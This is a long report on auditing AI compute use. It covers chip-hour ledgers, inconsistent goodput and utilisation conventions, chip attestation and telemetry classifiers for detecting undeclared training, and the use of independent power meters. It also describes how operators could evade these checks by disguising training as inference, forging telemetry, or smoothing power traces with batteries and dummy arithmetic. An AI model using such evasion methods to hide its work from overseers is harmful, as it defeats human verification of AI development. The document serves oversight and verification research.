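The own use reported by all the companies in the chain must add up to the installed total. If the sum is higher, two companies have claimed the same hours. If it is lower, two companies may each have assumed that the other would report the missing hours, or a tenant may not have filed.

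Such chains are probably common. According to *CEO Michael Intrator's 2025 Letter to Shareholders*, CoreWeave's customers include AI labs and some of the largest cloud companies, and nine of the ten leading model providers rely on its cloud. A survey that only asked each company how much computing it had could count many of CoreWeave's chips two or three times.

### Failed and repeated work

The ledger counts repeated steps as training, but a report is misleading if the operator also calls them useful. Reflection's run took up 6,144 chips for 21.9 days, or about 3.23 million chip-hours. At 77.0% goodput, about 2.49 million of those chip-hours produced steps that the company kept. Another 0.25 million went to other uses of the cluster, which leaves roughly half a million for failures, restarts and repeated steps.

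The losses grow with the size of the job. According to figures cited in *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on faster recovery from failures, a job on about 100,000 GPUs fails every 18 minutes, stalls for about 10 minutes each time, and saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, with each step taking about 20 seconds. The job would be running for 18 minutes out of every 28, or 64% of the time. But it must run for 33 minutes without a failure to reach the next checkpoint. If failures strike at random, only about 16% of attempts would last that long, and only about 22% of the elapsed time would go into steps the job keeps. A report that counted all running time as useful would show almost three times as much. Developers of such large jobs therefore need recovery methods that don't send the whole job back to its last checkpoint, and *PHOENIX* proposes one.

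A verifier can check the claimed figure from the finished model:

share of time kept = steps in the final run × typical time per step ÷ elapsed time

If a model finished after 75,000 steps of 20 seconds each, the kept steps took 417 hours. If the job held its chips for 21 days, or 504 hours, those steps filled 83% of that time, and an operator that claimed 97% would have to explain the difference.

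Published figures for this share don't all follow the same convention. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), Meta reported more than 90% effective training time for Llama 3, despite 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and ByteDance's recovery system ByteRobust achieved 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs. Reflection's lower figure of 77.0% isn't directly comparable with these because it includes the days its cluster spent on other work. *MoFa* (2025) uses a ratio that subtracts time spent on start-up, recovery and checkpoint saving but leaves out time in the queue. A job that waited 10 hours and then ran for 90, with 81 of them effective, would score 90% by that definition and 81% if queue time were counted.

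*From Detection to Recovery* uses different units to compare automatic and manual recovery on the 504-GPU cluster. It counts a chain of automatic retries as a success if any one of them works, but counts each manually started session separately. On this basis, automatic retries succeeded in 4 of 12 chains (33.3%) and 13 of 104 manual sessions reached training (12.5%), so the paper concludes that the automatic rate is about 2.7 times as high. Grouping the manual sessions into chains would probably have raised their rate. Downtime is a fairer comparison. The median was 1.9 hours with automatic recovery and 3.3 hours with manual recovery, although only four recoveries were automatic.

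### Peak speeds and chips of different generations

Because peak speed depends on the number format, an operator can raise its stated capacity by quoting the peak for a format that its jobs don't use. A GB200 has about 2.5 times the peak of an H100 when both work at 16 bits. Comparing the GB200's 8-bit peak with the H100's 16-bit peak doubles the ratio to five. In August 2025, Nvidia told investors that its GB300 was 10 to 50 times more energy-efficient than the H100's generation, depending on the configuration and the use of 4-bit numbers. SiliconANGLE (2025) pointed out that the company had not described the workloads or the accuracy. A report should state the format next to every peak, so that a verifier can compare it with the format in the job logs. Zhou and Tang's version of China's national capacity figure specifies 16 bits, but Xinhua's English version omits the format.

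Even with one format for every chip, counting old and new chips as equals can turn the picture of a fleet upside down. Consider an operator that serves users on 8,000 A100s and trains models on 2,000 GB200s:

| Work | Chip-hours in a month (millions) | Share of chip-hours | Share of peak arithmetic at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference on A100s | 5.76 | 80% | 33% |
| Training on GB200s | 1.44 | 20% | 67% |

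By chip-hours this company mostly serves users, and by arithmetic capacity it mostly trains models. To put the two on one scale, a regulator can convert them into hours of a reference chip such as the H100:

standard chip-hours = chip-hours × the chip's peak rate ÷ the reference chip's peak rate

The A100s supply 1.80 million H100-hours and the GB200s 3.60 million. Converting by operations per second suits training, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit, but it undervalues the older chips for generating text, where memory speed is usually the limit. An H100 can do about 3.2 times as many operations per second as an A100, but it reads its memory only about 1.6 times as fast. If the regulator converted by memory speed instead, the A100s would count as about 3.5 million H100-hours, nearly twice as many.

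No single rate for converting between chip models suits both training and text generation. A rule should therefore make the hours used on each chip model the primary record and allow converted totals only for a stated purpose. Conversions should be based on arithmetic speed for training thresholds and on memory speed for text generation. The regulator should publish the rates so that an operator can't choose one that makes its training share look smaller.

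Tokens per watt could serve as data centres' key measure of energy efficiency, as Zheng proposed, but a token-based unit would be a poor replacement for peak speed when converting different chips to a common unit, because software changes token output so quickly. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* claims an improvement of up to five times in a single month on one model, DeepSeek V4, so a fleet measured this way could appear to grow fivefold with no added chips.

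Peak figures also don't show whether anyone can use the chips. Guancha argues that a cluster of 1,000 cards with slow connections and crude scheduling may achieve less than a well-tuned cluster of 200. According to Guo, Chinese centres with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips have more customers than they can serve, while most of those with lesser-known brands are idle. A national total in operations per second includes all of these chips, even the idle ones.

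### Research budgets and product budgets

An operator can also move the same computing between research and products. Epoch AI has estimated how three AI companies divided their compute spending in 2025:

| Company and period | Research and development compute | Inference compute | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, full year | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
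| Z.ai, first half | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from the documents they published when they went public. For Anthropic, Epoch AI used press reports of $4.5 billion in revenue and a gross margin of 40%, meaning that 40% of revenue was left after the direct costs of serving customers. It assumed the other 60% was spent on inference. Epoch AI describes these estimates as somewhat speculative because the accounting is uncertain.

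A modest reclassification would change the company's reported figures a good deal. Suppose $0.5 billion of its research spending had paid for employees to use finished models, and the company moved that amount to the cost of its products. Its gross margin would drop from 40% to 29%, and the research share of compute from 60% to 53%, with no change in how the chips were used.

The temptation depends on who will read the report. A company that is selling shares would like this spending to count as research, because its products then look more profitable. The same company would rather call it product use if there is a cap on AI research. A regulator can use this conflict by asking the company to reconcile the ledger with its published accounts. If the accounts assign 70% of compute costs to research but the ledger assigns it only 50% of chip-hours, the company has to explain the gap. There may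 be a good reason for it, such as training on newer chips that cost more per hour.

### Telling a convention from a flattering choice

Many of these differences have innocent explanations. Reflection counted other work in a way that lowered its own goodput figure. *MoFa* explains that it leaves out queueing because pre-training jobs get priority. *From Detection to Recovery* defines both of its success rates, so readers can see why they don't match. Xinhua's English wording may just be a loose translation.

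Regulators seldom need to prove intent, which is hard to do. A more useful warning sign is a change of definition just when the old one would have produced a worse figure. In the month when faults doubled, the operator with 10,000 chips would have had to report a fall in utilisation from 90% to 85.3% of installed hours. If it switched to available hours that month, it could report a rise from 90% to 94.7%. The operator should recalculate earlier figures after any change of definition. In this case, both months come to 94.7%, which shows no improvement.

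### What a utilisation target rewards

An 85% minimum utilisation rate, which a government might set in response to idle chips, would be a mistake for the live service with 4,000 chips. The service uses 2,900 chips on average, so the operator could meet the target by shrinking it to about 3,410, but it would then be some 490 chips short at the daily peak, with no spares for breakdowns. The operator could instead keep all 4,000 and find another 12,000 chip-hours of work a day. Batch jobs would be a sensible way to fill the quiet hours if enough of them were waiting. If not, the operator could still meet the target by running a program that multiplies random numbers. On H100s rated at 700 watts, this could waste up to 8.4 megawatt-hours of electricity a day, while raising both the allocation rate and the device-busy rate.

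Targets for size can also go wrong, as China's experience shows. Huxiu reports that local governments judged their computing centres by investment, number of racks and peak operations per second, while potential customers cared about the price of a chip-hour and the cost of inference. Officials could therefore meet all their targets before the centres had any customers. An earlier national plan, for 2021 to 2023, combined growth in racks with a goal for utilisation, which The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* describes as a "60 percent increase in utilisation rates". That could mean an increase of 60% or an increase to 60%. If utilisation started at 50%, the first would raise it to 80%, and the second would add only ten percentage points. Targets for racks and utilisation also conflict, since each new rack lowers utilisation until someone uses it.

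Economic Daily recommends that new centres have specific uses and buyers before they get approval, and that governments give computing vouchers to users instead of subsidising builders. Vouchers would at least direct money towards jobs that somebody wants to run, though they could also pay for work that isn't worth its cost. The newspaper describes some centres that stayed underused because their staff didn't know the chips' software well, until the supplier's engineers raised utilisation above 80%. Missing a fixed utilisation target would have shown those centres that they had a problem, but not that they needed engineers more than customers.

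A regulator can ask the operator to justify its reserve instead of setting a target for it. The operator would state how many chips it keeps free, whether they are for peaks or for failures, and the most it has needed at once in the past year. A reserve of 300 chips with a highest use of 280 looks like sound engineering. If an operator held 1,500 and had never needed more than 200, the regulator could reasonably ask what the other 1,300 were for.

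## Auditing operator records and chip telemetry

Every entry on the form, including the operator's explanation of its reserve, comes from the operator's own records. The EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, and Ansari (2026) found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that none of them had an independent technical way to check those figures. An auditor can still check a good deal by ordinary methods. The steps are to confirm which chips exist, reconcile the ledger with other records, sample jobs, compare each job with its chips' readings, and judge discrepancies against a tolerance set in advance.

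*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking that declared work is what the operator says it is from checking that nothing is undeclared. An audit needs both, because an operator could describe every job on its list correctly and still omit others. An audit of a known site cannot find a data centre that the operator has kept secret, so finding one depends on purchase records, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

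### Confirming which chips exist

The operator gives the auditor a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and its delivery records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how inspectors would use such documents to enforce export controls. The inspectors would read the serial numbers on a random sample of chips and compare them with the list and the rack records. American rules already require one class of approved data centres to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

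A serial-number sticker is weak evidence that the real machine is on site. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers after the real machines had left for China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of everyone who shows them round, look for signs of tampering on the labels and test that the equipment works.

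Export inspectors mainly worry about missing chips, but a workload auditor also has to look for extra ones, since an operator could run undeclared work on chips it left off the list. The auditor should therefore pick some chips from the list and check that they are in the data centre, then pick some chips in the data centre and check that they are on the list.

A chip can also identify itself electronically. As *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains, Nvidia builds a unique secret key into each GPU that supports confidential computing, which protects data while the chip processes it. The auditor's software follows a chain of five certificates from the chip to Nvidia's root certificate. The software uses its own copy of the root certificate so that a compromised driver can't supply a false one. It then checks the chip's signature on a report of the chip's state.

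Many rented chips don't offer this service to their users. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a program for those chips that measures how long each processing unit takes to reach different parts of the chip's memory, and uses the pattern of timings as a fingerprint. On one GPU under full load for six hours, the typical variation was 0.09 clock cycles. The program also told two GPUs apart with 100% accuracy, but they were different products with different numbers of processing units. A cluster may hold thousands of identical H100s, and this test didn't establish that the program could tell one from another. Alpay and Alpay do cite earlier work that separated chips of the same model by other timing effects.

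The program is more convincing as a check on the type of chip. A V100, an H200 and a B200 each showed a different memory layout, so the program would probably detect an operator listing one as another. Whoever controls the server can refuse to run the program, so the method isn't tamper-proof. Alpay and Alpay consider the manufacturer's key stronger evidence wherever a chip has one.

### Reconciling the ledger with other records

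Once the auditor knows the operator has 10,000 chips, the ledger for a 30-day month must add up to 7.2 million chip-hours. The job logs should account for the 6.48 million allocated hours, and repair tickets for the 0.36 million unavailable ones. The remaining 0.36 million should match the gaps between jobs.

Bills provide a second record, which another company has a reason to check. The chip-hours that a developer reports as received should match its provider's invoices, though some differences have harmless causes. Suppose a provider rents out eight-chip servers 20,000 times in a month and rounds each rental up to a whole hour. The bills would exceed actual use by an average of about half an hour per rental, or about 80,000 chip-hours in total. Rounding up would not explain logs that show more chip-hours than the bills.

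Energy use is a much coarser check. If the operator's chips draw 560 watts when busy and 100 watts otherwise, they should use about 3.4 gigawatt-hours over the 5.76 million busy chip-hours and 1.44 million other chip-hours. A 10% error in that estimate is equivalent to about 730,000 busy chip-hours, more than the operator's entire entry for batch inference. Even if outside power meters confirmed the total, the comparison could expose only a large block of undeclared work.

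An auditor who reconciles operations instead of chip-hours may also mistake legitimate work for undeclared work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes adding up all the declared and verified computing and comparing the total with what the chips could have done, to show that too little is left over for a forbidden training run. But a developer might declare a run of 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, because they repeated some steps to save memory. A third of the chips' work would then look unexplained. Counting chip-hours avoids this problem because the repeated steps take place within the same job.

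### What a cloud provider can see

When a developer rents its chips, the provider holds records that the developer can't easily change. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, developed this into a proposal for cloud providers to act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, much as banks keep records on their customers and report suspicious transactions. They examined providers' privacy policies and interviewed six commercial providers to find out what they already collect:

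| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, times of access | Yes |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes |
| Cluster | Power use, traffic between servers | Yes |
| Server | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers do |
| Contents of the work | Code, training data, model settings | No |

Heim and colleagues judge that customers would find it very difficult or impossible to alter the billing data, because the provider produces it. Providers generally don't look at customers' code and data without permission, except to keep a cluster running or to meet a legal demand.

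Billing data alone can rule out large training runs for many customers. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days could perform at most 2.6 × 10^24 operations, even if every chip ran at its theoretical peak throughout. That customer can't have trained a model past the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations on those chips in that month. The provider only needs to look more closely at its largest customers and at those who might be combining its chips with another company's.

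For these customers, Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider ask what the chips are for and compare the answer with cluster and server data. In 2024, they expected large training runs to stand out by their size, steady rate of work, distinctive traffic between servers and limited contact with the internet. They cite software that reached 95% accuracy in distinguishing AI workloads with ten model designs, but warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake could lead to a false report to a regulator.

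The provider's records are less useful as evidence when the provider belongs to the same company as the developer. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that supply their own computing, so that nobody could escape them by calling the work internal. But Meta, for example, would still be keeping the records of its own cluster, so an auditor would have to test them as thoroughly as the ledger.

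### Drawing the sample

The auditor should choose the sample only after the operator has finalised its records, for example by filing a cryptographic commitment to them. Otherwise the operator could correct only the records it knew the auditor would open.

The chance that a random sample contains at least one wrong record is:

chance = 1 − (1 − error rate)^(sample size)

If 1% of the records are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one error, because the chance that all 300 are right is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. Detecting an error rate of 5% with the same confidence takes 59 records, while detecting a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000. The size of the log hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

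Giving every record an equal chance of selection works badly when a few jobs account for much of the chip-hours. Suppose the month's log has 50,000 jobs, and 50 of them account for half of the chip-hours. A random sample of 300 records would miss all 50 about 74% of the time, yet an error in just one of them could change the report. For example, a pre-training job that ran on 1,000 chips for ten days used 240,000 chip-hours. If the operator's actual experiments also used 240,000 chip-hours, misfiling that job as an experiment would double the reported total for experiments.

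The remedy is to sample chip-hours instead of records, as financial auditors often sample invoices by value. The auditor lists all 7.2 million installed chip-hours job by job, picks a random starting point among the first 24,000 and takes every 24,000th chip-hour from there. The auditor then examines the entry that each of these 300 chip-hours belongs to. Any job of at least 24,000 chip-hours, such as 1,000 chips for a day, is certain to be sampled. The ten-day job is sampled ten times, on different chips or at different times, so the auditor can check that all its chips were doing the same work. About 30 of the 300 chip-hours will fall on chips that the operator listed as unallocated or unavailable, so the auditor can also check whether those chips were really idle.

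If all 300 hours are correct, the auditor can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the month, or 72,000 chip-hours, is wrong. H100s running at 40% of peak perform about 10^23 operations in 72,000 chip-hours, a hundredth of the EU threshold. For a fleet of a million H100s, though, 1% of a month is enough to reach the threshold. A regulator should therefore set the largest acceptable error in chip-hours or operations and calculate the sample size from that, which means more checks for larger fleets.

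Small categories may need their own samples. Only about ten of the 300 sampled hours would come from experiments, and if 5% of the hours in that category were wrong, ten checks would miss the problem 60% of the time. The regulator could ask for another 49 hours from that category to reach the 59 needed.

### Comparing each job with its telemetry

For each sampled hour, the auditor compares the job record with the chip's telemetry. Some checks are simple. Power and memory use should rise when the job starts and fall when it stops. A chip listed as in reserve may hold a model in memory but shouldn't be doing much arithmetic, and one listed as broken shouldn't be running a program at all.

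Telling training from inference is harder. Ansari noted in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested how well such methods work when the user is trying to disguise the work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reported such a test two months later. It used nine readings that Nvidia chips provide as standard: the device-busy rate, memory activity, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the chip's link to the server. The software collected each reading once a second without measurably slowing the work. None of the readings includes the model's weights, its training data or the user's code.

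Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They divided the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each, such as the average power and how regularly it rose and fell. A classifier of 400 decision trees then estimated the probability that the chip was training a model.

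Training leaves a distinctive trace partly because its backward pass roughly triples the arithmetic for a given amount of text. But a simple threshold isn't enough to identify it. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations of non-training work on one type of GPU, and 101 had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range typical of training. The classifier therefore also relies on how the readings change over time.

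The classifier distinguished training from all other work with 98.2% accuracy. It recognised 98.9% of training windows and mistook 3.06% of non-training windows for training. On undisguised work, its accuracy stayed above 99% even for a GPU model absent from its training data. On the hardest cases of deliberately disguised work, detection fell to between 43% and 87%.

Even a false-positive rate of 3% would cause trouble for a provider that checked every job. Suppose customers declare 1,000 jobs as inference and ten of them are really training. If the same error rates applied to whole jobs, the classifier would catch nearly all of the ten but would also flag about 30 of the 990 actual inference jobs, so three out of four alarms would be false. The software's operator can adjust the alarm threshold, but fewer false alarms mean more missed training. An alarm is therefore a reason to ask for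 more records, but it does not establish that the customer misdeclared the job.

The results are strong for the workloads Rahman and Tajdari tested, but an audit of a large cluster would cover much more. They used only single servers with up to eight Nvidia GPUs and didn't test services that handle many users at once, though live inference takes up a third of the operator's allocated hours. They expect large training jobs to remain distinctive because of the heavy traffic between chips. In their tests, the classifier detected disguised training much more reliably on several GPUs than on one.

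The ledger also makes distinctions that this classifier doesn't. Chips that generate rollouts are doing inference, so the classifier should label them as inference even though the ledger records their hours under post-training. The auditor would need the rollout sub-line to know which of these mismatches to expect, and could then check that those chips regularly receive new weights from the chips that train the model. The classifier also counts both pre-training and fine-tuning as training, so it is little help in checking a promise to pause only pre-training.

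### Protecting the readings from forgery

All of these results depend on the readings being genuine. That is a fairly safe assumption when a cloud provider monitors a customer who controls the programs but not the underlying server, but much less safe when a regulator monitors an operator that controls everything and could send invented figures.

Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that would be needed in the second case:

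- The chip has to supply its readings by a route that the operator can't alter, such as a protected part of its built-in software.
- It has to sign them with a key held in the hardware, in a way that prevents anyone from sending old readings again as new.
- The monitoring software has to prove that it is the approved version, so that the operator can't substitute one that labels everything as inference.

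Today's chips have some of the parts, including Nvidia's identity keys, but not a complete system shown to withstand a determined operator. Ansari points out that manufacturers designed the existing performance counters for debugging, and that the operator can reach them through the chip's built-in software. He cites an estimate that on-chip governance mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Until then, telemetry from the operator's own systems can help catch mistakes and careless misreporting, but it can't rule out a well-planned deception.

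Comparing the chip's readings with an outside measurement makes forgery harder. Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop computer to a plug that measured its power use. During ordinary work, each additional watt that the GPU reported corresponded to about 0.97 watts at the wall. This supports the accuracy of the readings from one machine that had not been tampered with, and it suggests how independent power meters could expose false readings.

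### When detailed profiling is worth the delay

An auditor can learn more about what a chip is running by collecting detailed performance counters, though this slows the chip down. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses these counters to check claims about a model without seeing its weights. The published code, sept-usc's *Wave*, includes tests of whether a model is at least as large, or at most as large, as the operator claims. This could expose a provider that charged for a large model while serving a smaller one. According to Rahman and Tajdari, the method uses 24 counters and identifies inference workloads with 87% to 93% accuracy. That range measures how well the method separates kinds of inference from each other, so it isn't comparable with Rahman and Tajdari's own 98.2%.

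Rahman and Tajdari put the added running time at 1,200% to 5,300%, so the work takes between 13 and 54 times as long. A service that normally starts its answer in two seconds would take between 26 and 108 seconds. According to NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide*, this kind of measurement is slow because a chip can collect only a limited number of counters at once, so the tool may have to run the same work several times, restoring the contents of the memory before each repeat.

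Nobody could run a live service under those conditions. But an auditor could take one copy of a model out of service for a short test, after the sample has raised a question about it. The methods answer different questions:

| Method | What it can establish | Effect on the work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine standard readings (Rahman and Tajdari) | Whether a chip is training a model | None measurable | The operator could forge them |
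| Detailed counters (Xu and colleagues) | Whether a model fits its claimed size | 13 to 54 times as long | Too slow for continuous use |
| Timing fingerprint (Alpay and Alpay) | Whether the chip is the expected type, and perhaps the same one | Takes some time on the chip | Not shown to separate identical models |
| Manufacturer's key (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*) | Whether the chip is a genuine Nvidia GPU, and which one | A brief check | Needs a supported chip and trust in Nvidia |

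For a routine audit, the standard readings and the manufacturer's key are the sensible starting point.

### Setting a tolerance and settling discrepancies

The regulator should publish a tolerance for each kind of evidence before the first audit. The ledger and the job logs come from the same scheduler, so the operator should explain any gap between them of more than about 0.5% (36,000 chip-hours in this case). Bills might differ by 1% or 2% because of rounding. For energy, a 10% tolerance may be realistic at first.

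For the sample, the tolerance should apply to the highest error rate that the results leave plausible:

| Wrong hours in a sample of 300 | Best estimate | Upper limit at 95% confidence | Upper limit in chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% | 72,000 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 114,000 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% | 151,000 |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% | 186,000 |

With a tolerance of 2%, the operator passes if the auditor finds errors in no more than one sampled hour. If the auditor found errors in two, they would need a larger sample. If another 300 hours were all correct, the upper limit on the error rate would fall to about 1.1%.

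An alarm from the classifier doesn't count as a wrong hour until the auditor has investigated it. About 115 of the 300 hours would be inference, and if the auditor tested one window from each, three or four false alarms would be normal. If the errors were independent, ten or more would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The errors may not be independent, because the classifier could repeatedly misread one unusual service, so the auditor should first check whether the alarms come from the same job.

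If a record lacks telemetry readings, the auditor should count that hour as wrong unless the operator can explain the gap, for instance with a log showing that an engineer had paused the counters to diagnose a fault. The auditor shouldn't replace the record with another one, because an operator could then hide records from the audit by withholding their readings.

When the auditor finds a discrepancy, the operator should have a fixed time, perhaps ten working days, to explain it using records made when the job ran. If the cause is a clerical mistake, the operator corrects the ledger and checks similar jobs for the same mistake. If the auditor and operator interpret a category differently, the regulator decides what it means and publishes the decision for other operators. If there is no good explanation, the auditor examines every job from the same team or group of chips and interviews the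 staff who ran them. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes useful because neither depends on the chips, but caution that it is unclear how well these methods work when the people involved are loyal or good at lying.

The direction of the errors matters as well as their number. Three mistakes that shift hours at random between categories suggest poor record-keeping, but if all three record training hours as inference in a month when the operator had promised to train less, they justify a wider search even if their total is within the tolerance.

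### What telemetry cannot show

A chip's readings don't show whether it is serving a customer or the operator's own staff, because a model does the same work for both. To check the 1.20 million chip-hours that the operator assigned to external customers, an auditor has to compare customer accounts with bills and token counts. A sample of customers could confirm their usage directly.

Chip telemetry also doesn't show whether a batch job summarises documents for a customer or produces training data for the operator's next model. The evidence for the operator's tags is in project records, account permissions and the output's storage location. If the operator tagged 0.12 million staff hours as research when the true figure was 0.20 million, only this evidence would reveal the error.

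The readings also don't show whether the work was useful. An abandoned training run can look the same as one that produces the developer's best model. Counting the steps that went into a finished model helps with successful runs, but experiments and discarded models may leave no finished product to examine.

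## Checking activity with independent power meters

A power meter owned by the verifier avoids the main weakness of chip telemetry, which is that the operator could forge the readings. The meter clamps round a supply cable or sits on a switchboard, and its data reach the verifier without passing through the operator's software. But it measures only power, so the verifier has to infer what the chips are doing from changes in their power draw.

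### Why training has a rhythm

The chips in a large training job compute and exchange results in lockstep. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) explains that computing takes much more power than communicating, so the whole cluster's demand rises and falls with each step. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while it computes and 7 while it communicates. The dips are shallower when the software lets chips keep computing while they exchange data. The model of training power in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) assumes a drop of about 30%.

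A step often takes about a second, but it can take much longer. In the 100,000-GPU job that *PHOENIX* describes, each step takes about 20 seconds, and the power trace that Jensen and colleagues used to test their equipment has its largest dips about 22 seconds apart.

Live inference lacks this regular pattern because requests arrive at irregular times, and the server adds new ones to its batch and removes finished ones at every step. Processing a prompt draws a short burst of power, and generating the answer draws less power.

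The contrast grows with the number of chips. If 10,000 chips all swing by 300 watts in step, the building's demand swings by 3 megawatts. If they fluctuate independently by the same amount, most of the changes cancel out and the total typically varies by only about 30 kilowatts, because independent fluctuations add up in proportion to the square root of the number of chips. A meter on a whole building can therefore detect a rhythm that is faint on one chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a single A100, which does not have to synchronise with other chips, and found that the training rhythm changed its power draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts.

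### From the chip to the building's meter

Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe the path that electricity takes at a Meta site with 150 megawatts of power and about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs. Each of the five buildings has 12 main switchboards. These feed smaller switchboards, which feed panels, and each panel feeds several racks. The further a meter is from the chips, the more it adds together:

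| Position of the meter | GPUs behind it | What else it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Supply cable of one chip | 1 | Nothing |
| GPU rack | 36 | Processors, fans and network cards |
| Main switchboard | About 1,400 on average | Storage, network equipment and cooling |
| Building | About 17,000 on average | Every job in the building |

A building meter misses the fastest changes in a chip's power use, because components in the power supplies even them out and the meter might take only ten readings a second. A probe on the chip's cable can take ten million. The building meter can still show the rhythm of whole training steps, but not the finer pattern within each step.

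Other equipment also makes the readings harder to interpret. Meta planned for cooling and similar systems to take about a tenth of each main switchboard's 3 megawatts, but on hot days they sometimes took more. Cooling changes slowly, so it hardly interferes with a one-second rhythm, but it makes the chips' total energy harder to estimate. The verifier could not easily use Meta's own meters instead. The company found that readings from the power supplies in its racks are consistently too high, and it corrects them with sensors on the panels. Its monitoring system reads the electrical equipment every three seconds at best, which is too slow to follow a step that lasts one second.

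Power meters may lose the most information when operators smooth their demand to protect the grid. Rapid swings in demand can damage generators and other grid equipment. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, issued an alert in May 2026 with seven actions for the organisations it regulates, after it had observed large computing loads oscillating within seconds (*Large Loads Action Plan*, 2026). Operators already have several ways to smooth their demand. Meta's software fills the dips with dummy arithmetic that draws up to 800 watts per chip. It slowed training by less than 3% and completely removed the training pulses from the site's power trace. Jensen and colleagues put batteries beside the racks, so that the load on equipment further up the line changes only gradually. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes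 timing several jobs so that their swings partly cancel out.

Batteries or dummy arithmetic can smooth out the rhythm that training creates in a cluster's power draw, so a missing rhythm is weak evidence that nobody is training. If a battery smooths the draw, the verifier can put a second meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. Dummy arithmetic is harder to counter because it levels the power demand of the chips themselves.

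### Recognising unfamiliar models on one chip

The best measurements so far come from single chips, where this mixing and smoothing don't occur. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe round the supply cable of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings at 10 million readings a second. Of these, 680 came from 17 open-weight models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each running inference and three forms of training. The other 250 covered 25 non-AI workloads, including sorting, matrix multiplication and an idle chip.

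Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Labelling every recording as training would have been right 55% of the time. In each test, they used models whose recordings they had kept out of the training data, so the classifier had to recognise the kind of work rather than a particular model. The clearest sign of training was a dip in current at the end of a step, when the chip updates the model's weights. The current dips because memory speed limits the update, and inference has no equivalent. Accuracy remained about 95% at 38,000 readings a second, so a much cheaper recorder might do, though it would still be thousands of times faster than a building meter.

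The test's inference recordings covered only models processing prompts and left out answer generation, an important part of inference. Every workload also ran in a continuous loop, whereas the load on a live service varies with user demand. A regulator shouldn't assume that the 97% figure would hold for a chatbot on another type of chip.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. They tested the classifier on each disguise after giving it examples of the other three. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises and between 48% and 88% for the fourth. Detection of the fourth rose to at least 98% when they added a rule that checks for the weight update. The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%.

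### Finding training in a simulated building

Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a verifier could detect training from a building's power meter. They had no recordings from a real building, so they simulated the readings, using Ko and Zhu's model for training jobs and their own for inference jobs. In each simulated building, one large job accounted for 90% of the AI workload's peak power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The software had to classify the large job as training or inference from five minutes of readings.

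Looking for a peak at one fixed frequency detected 98% of training runs with a perfectly steady rhythm, but only 59% when the rhythm wandered slightly. Real jobs speed up and slow down as chips overheat, network links become congested or one faulty machine delays the others.

Their solution was to follow the rhythm as it moved:

1. The software divides the five minutes into overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
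2. For each frame, it calculates how strongly the power varies at each frequency.
3. It finds the path through the frames that stays on the strongest variation, with a penalty for every jump in frequency.
4. If the average strength along that path is above a threshold, it reports training.

Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of windows without a large training job would exceed it. The software then detected every undisguised training run with a steady or moderately wandering rhythm, and 96% of those whose rhythm wandered most.

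This works only with a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33% at one reading a second. It fell to 32% when each reading was averaged over a whole second, because the rise and fall in power during a one-second step then cancel out. Polling every three seconds, as Meta does, would miss most of the signal, so the verifier would have to install its own meter or ask the operator for a faster one.

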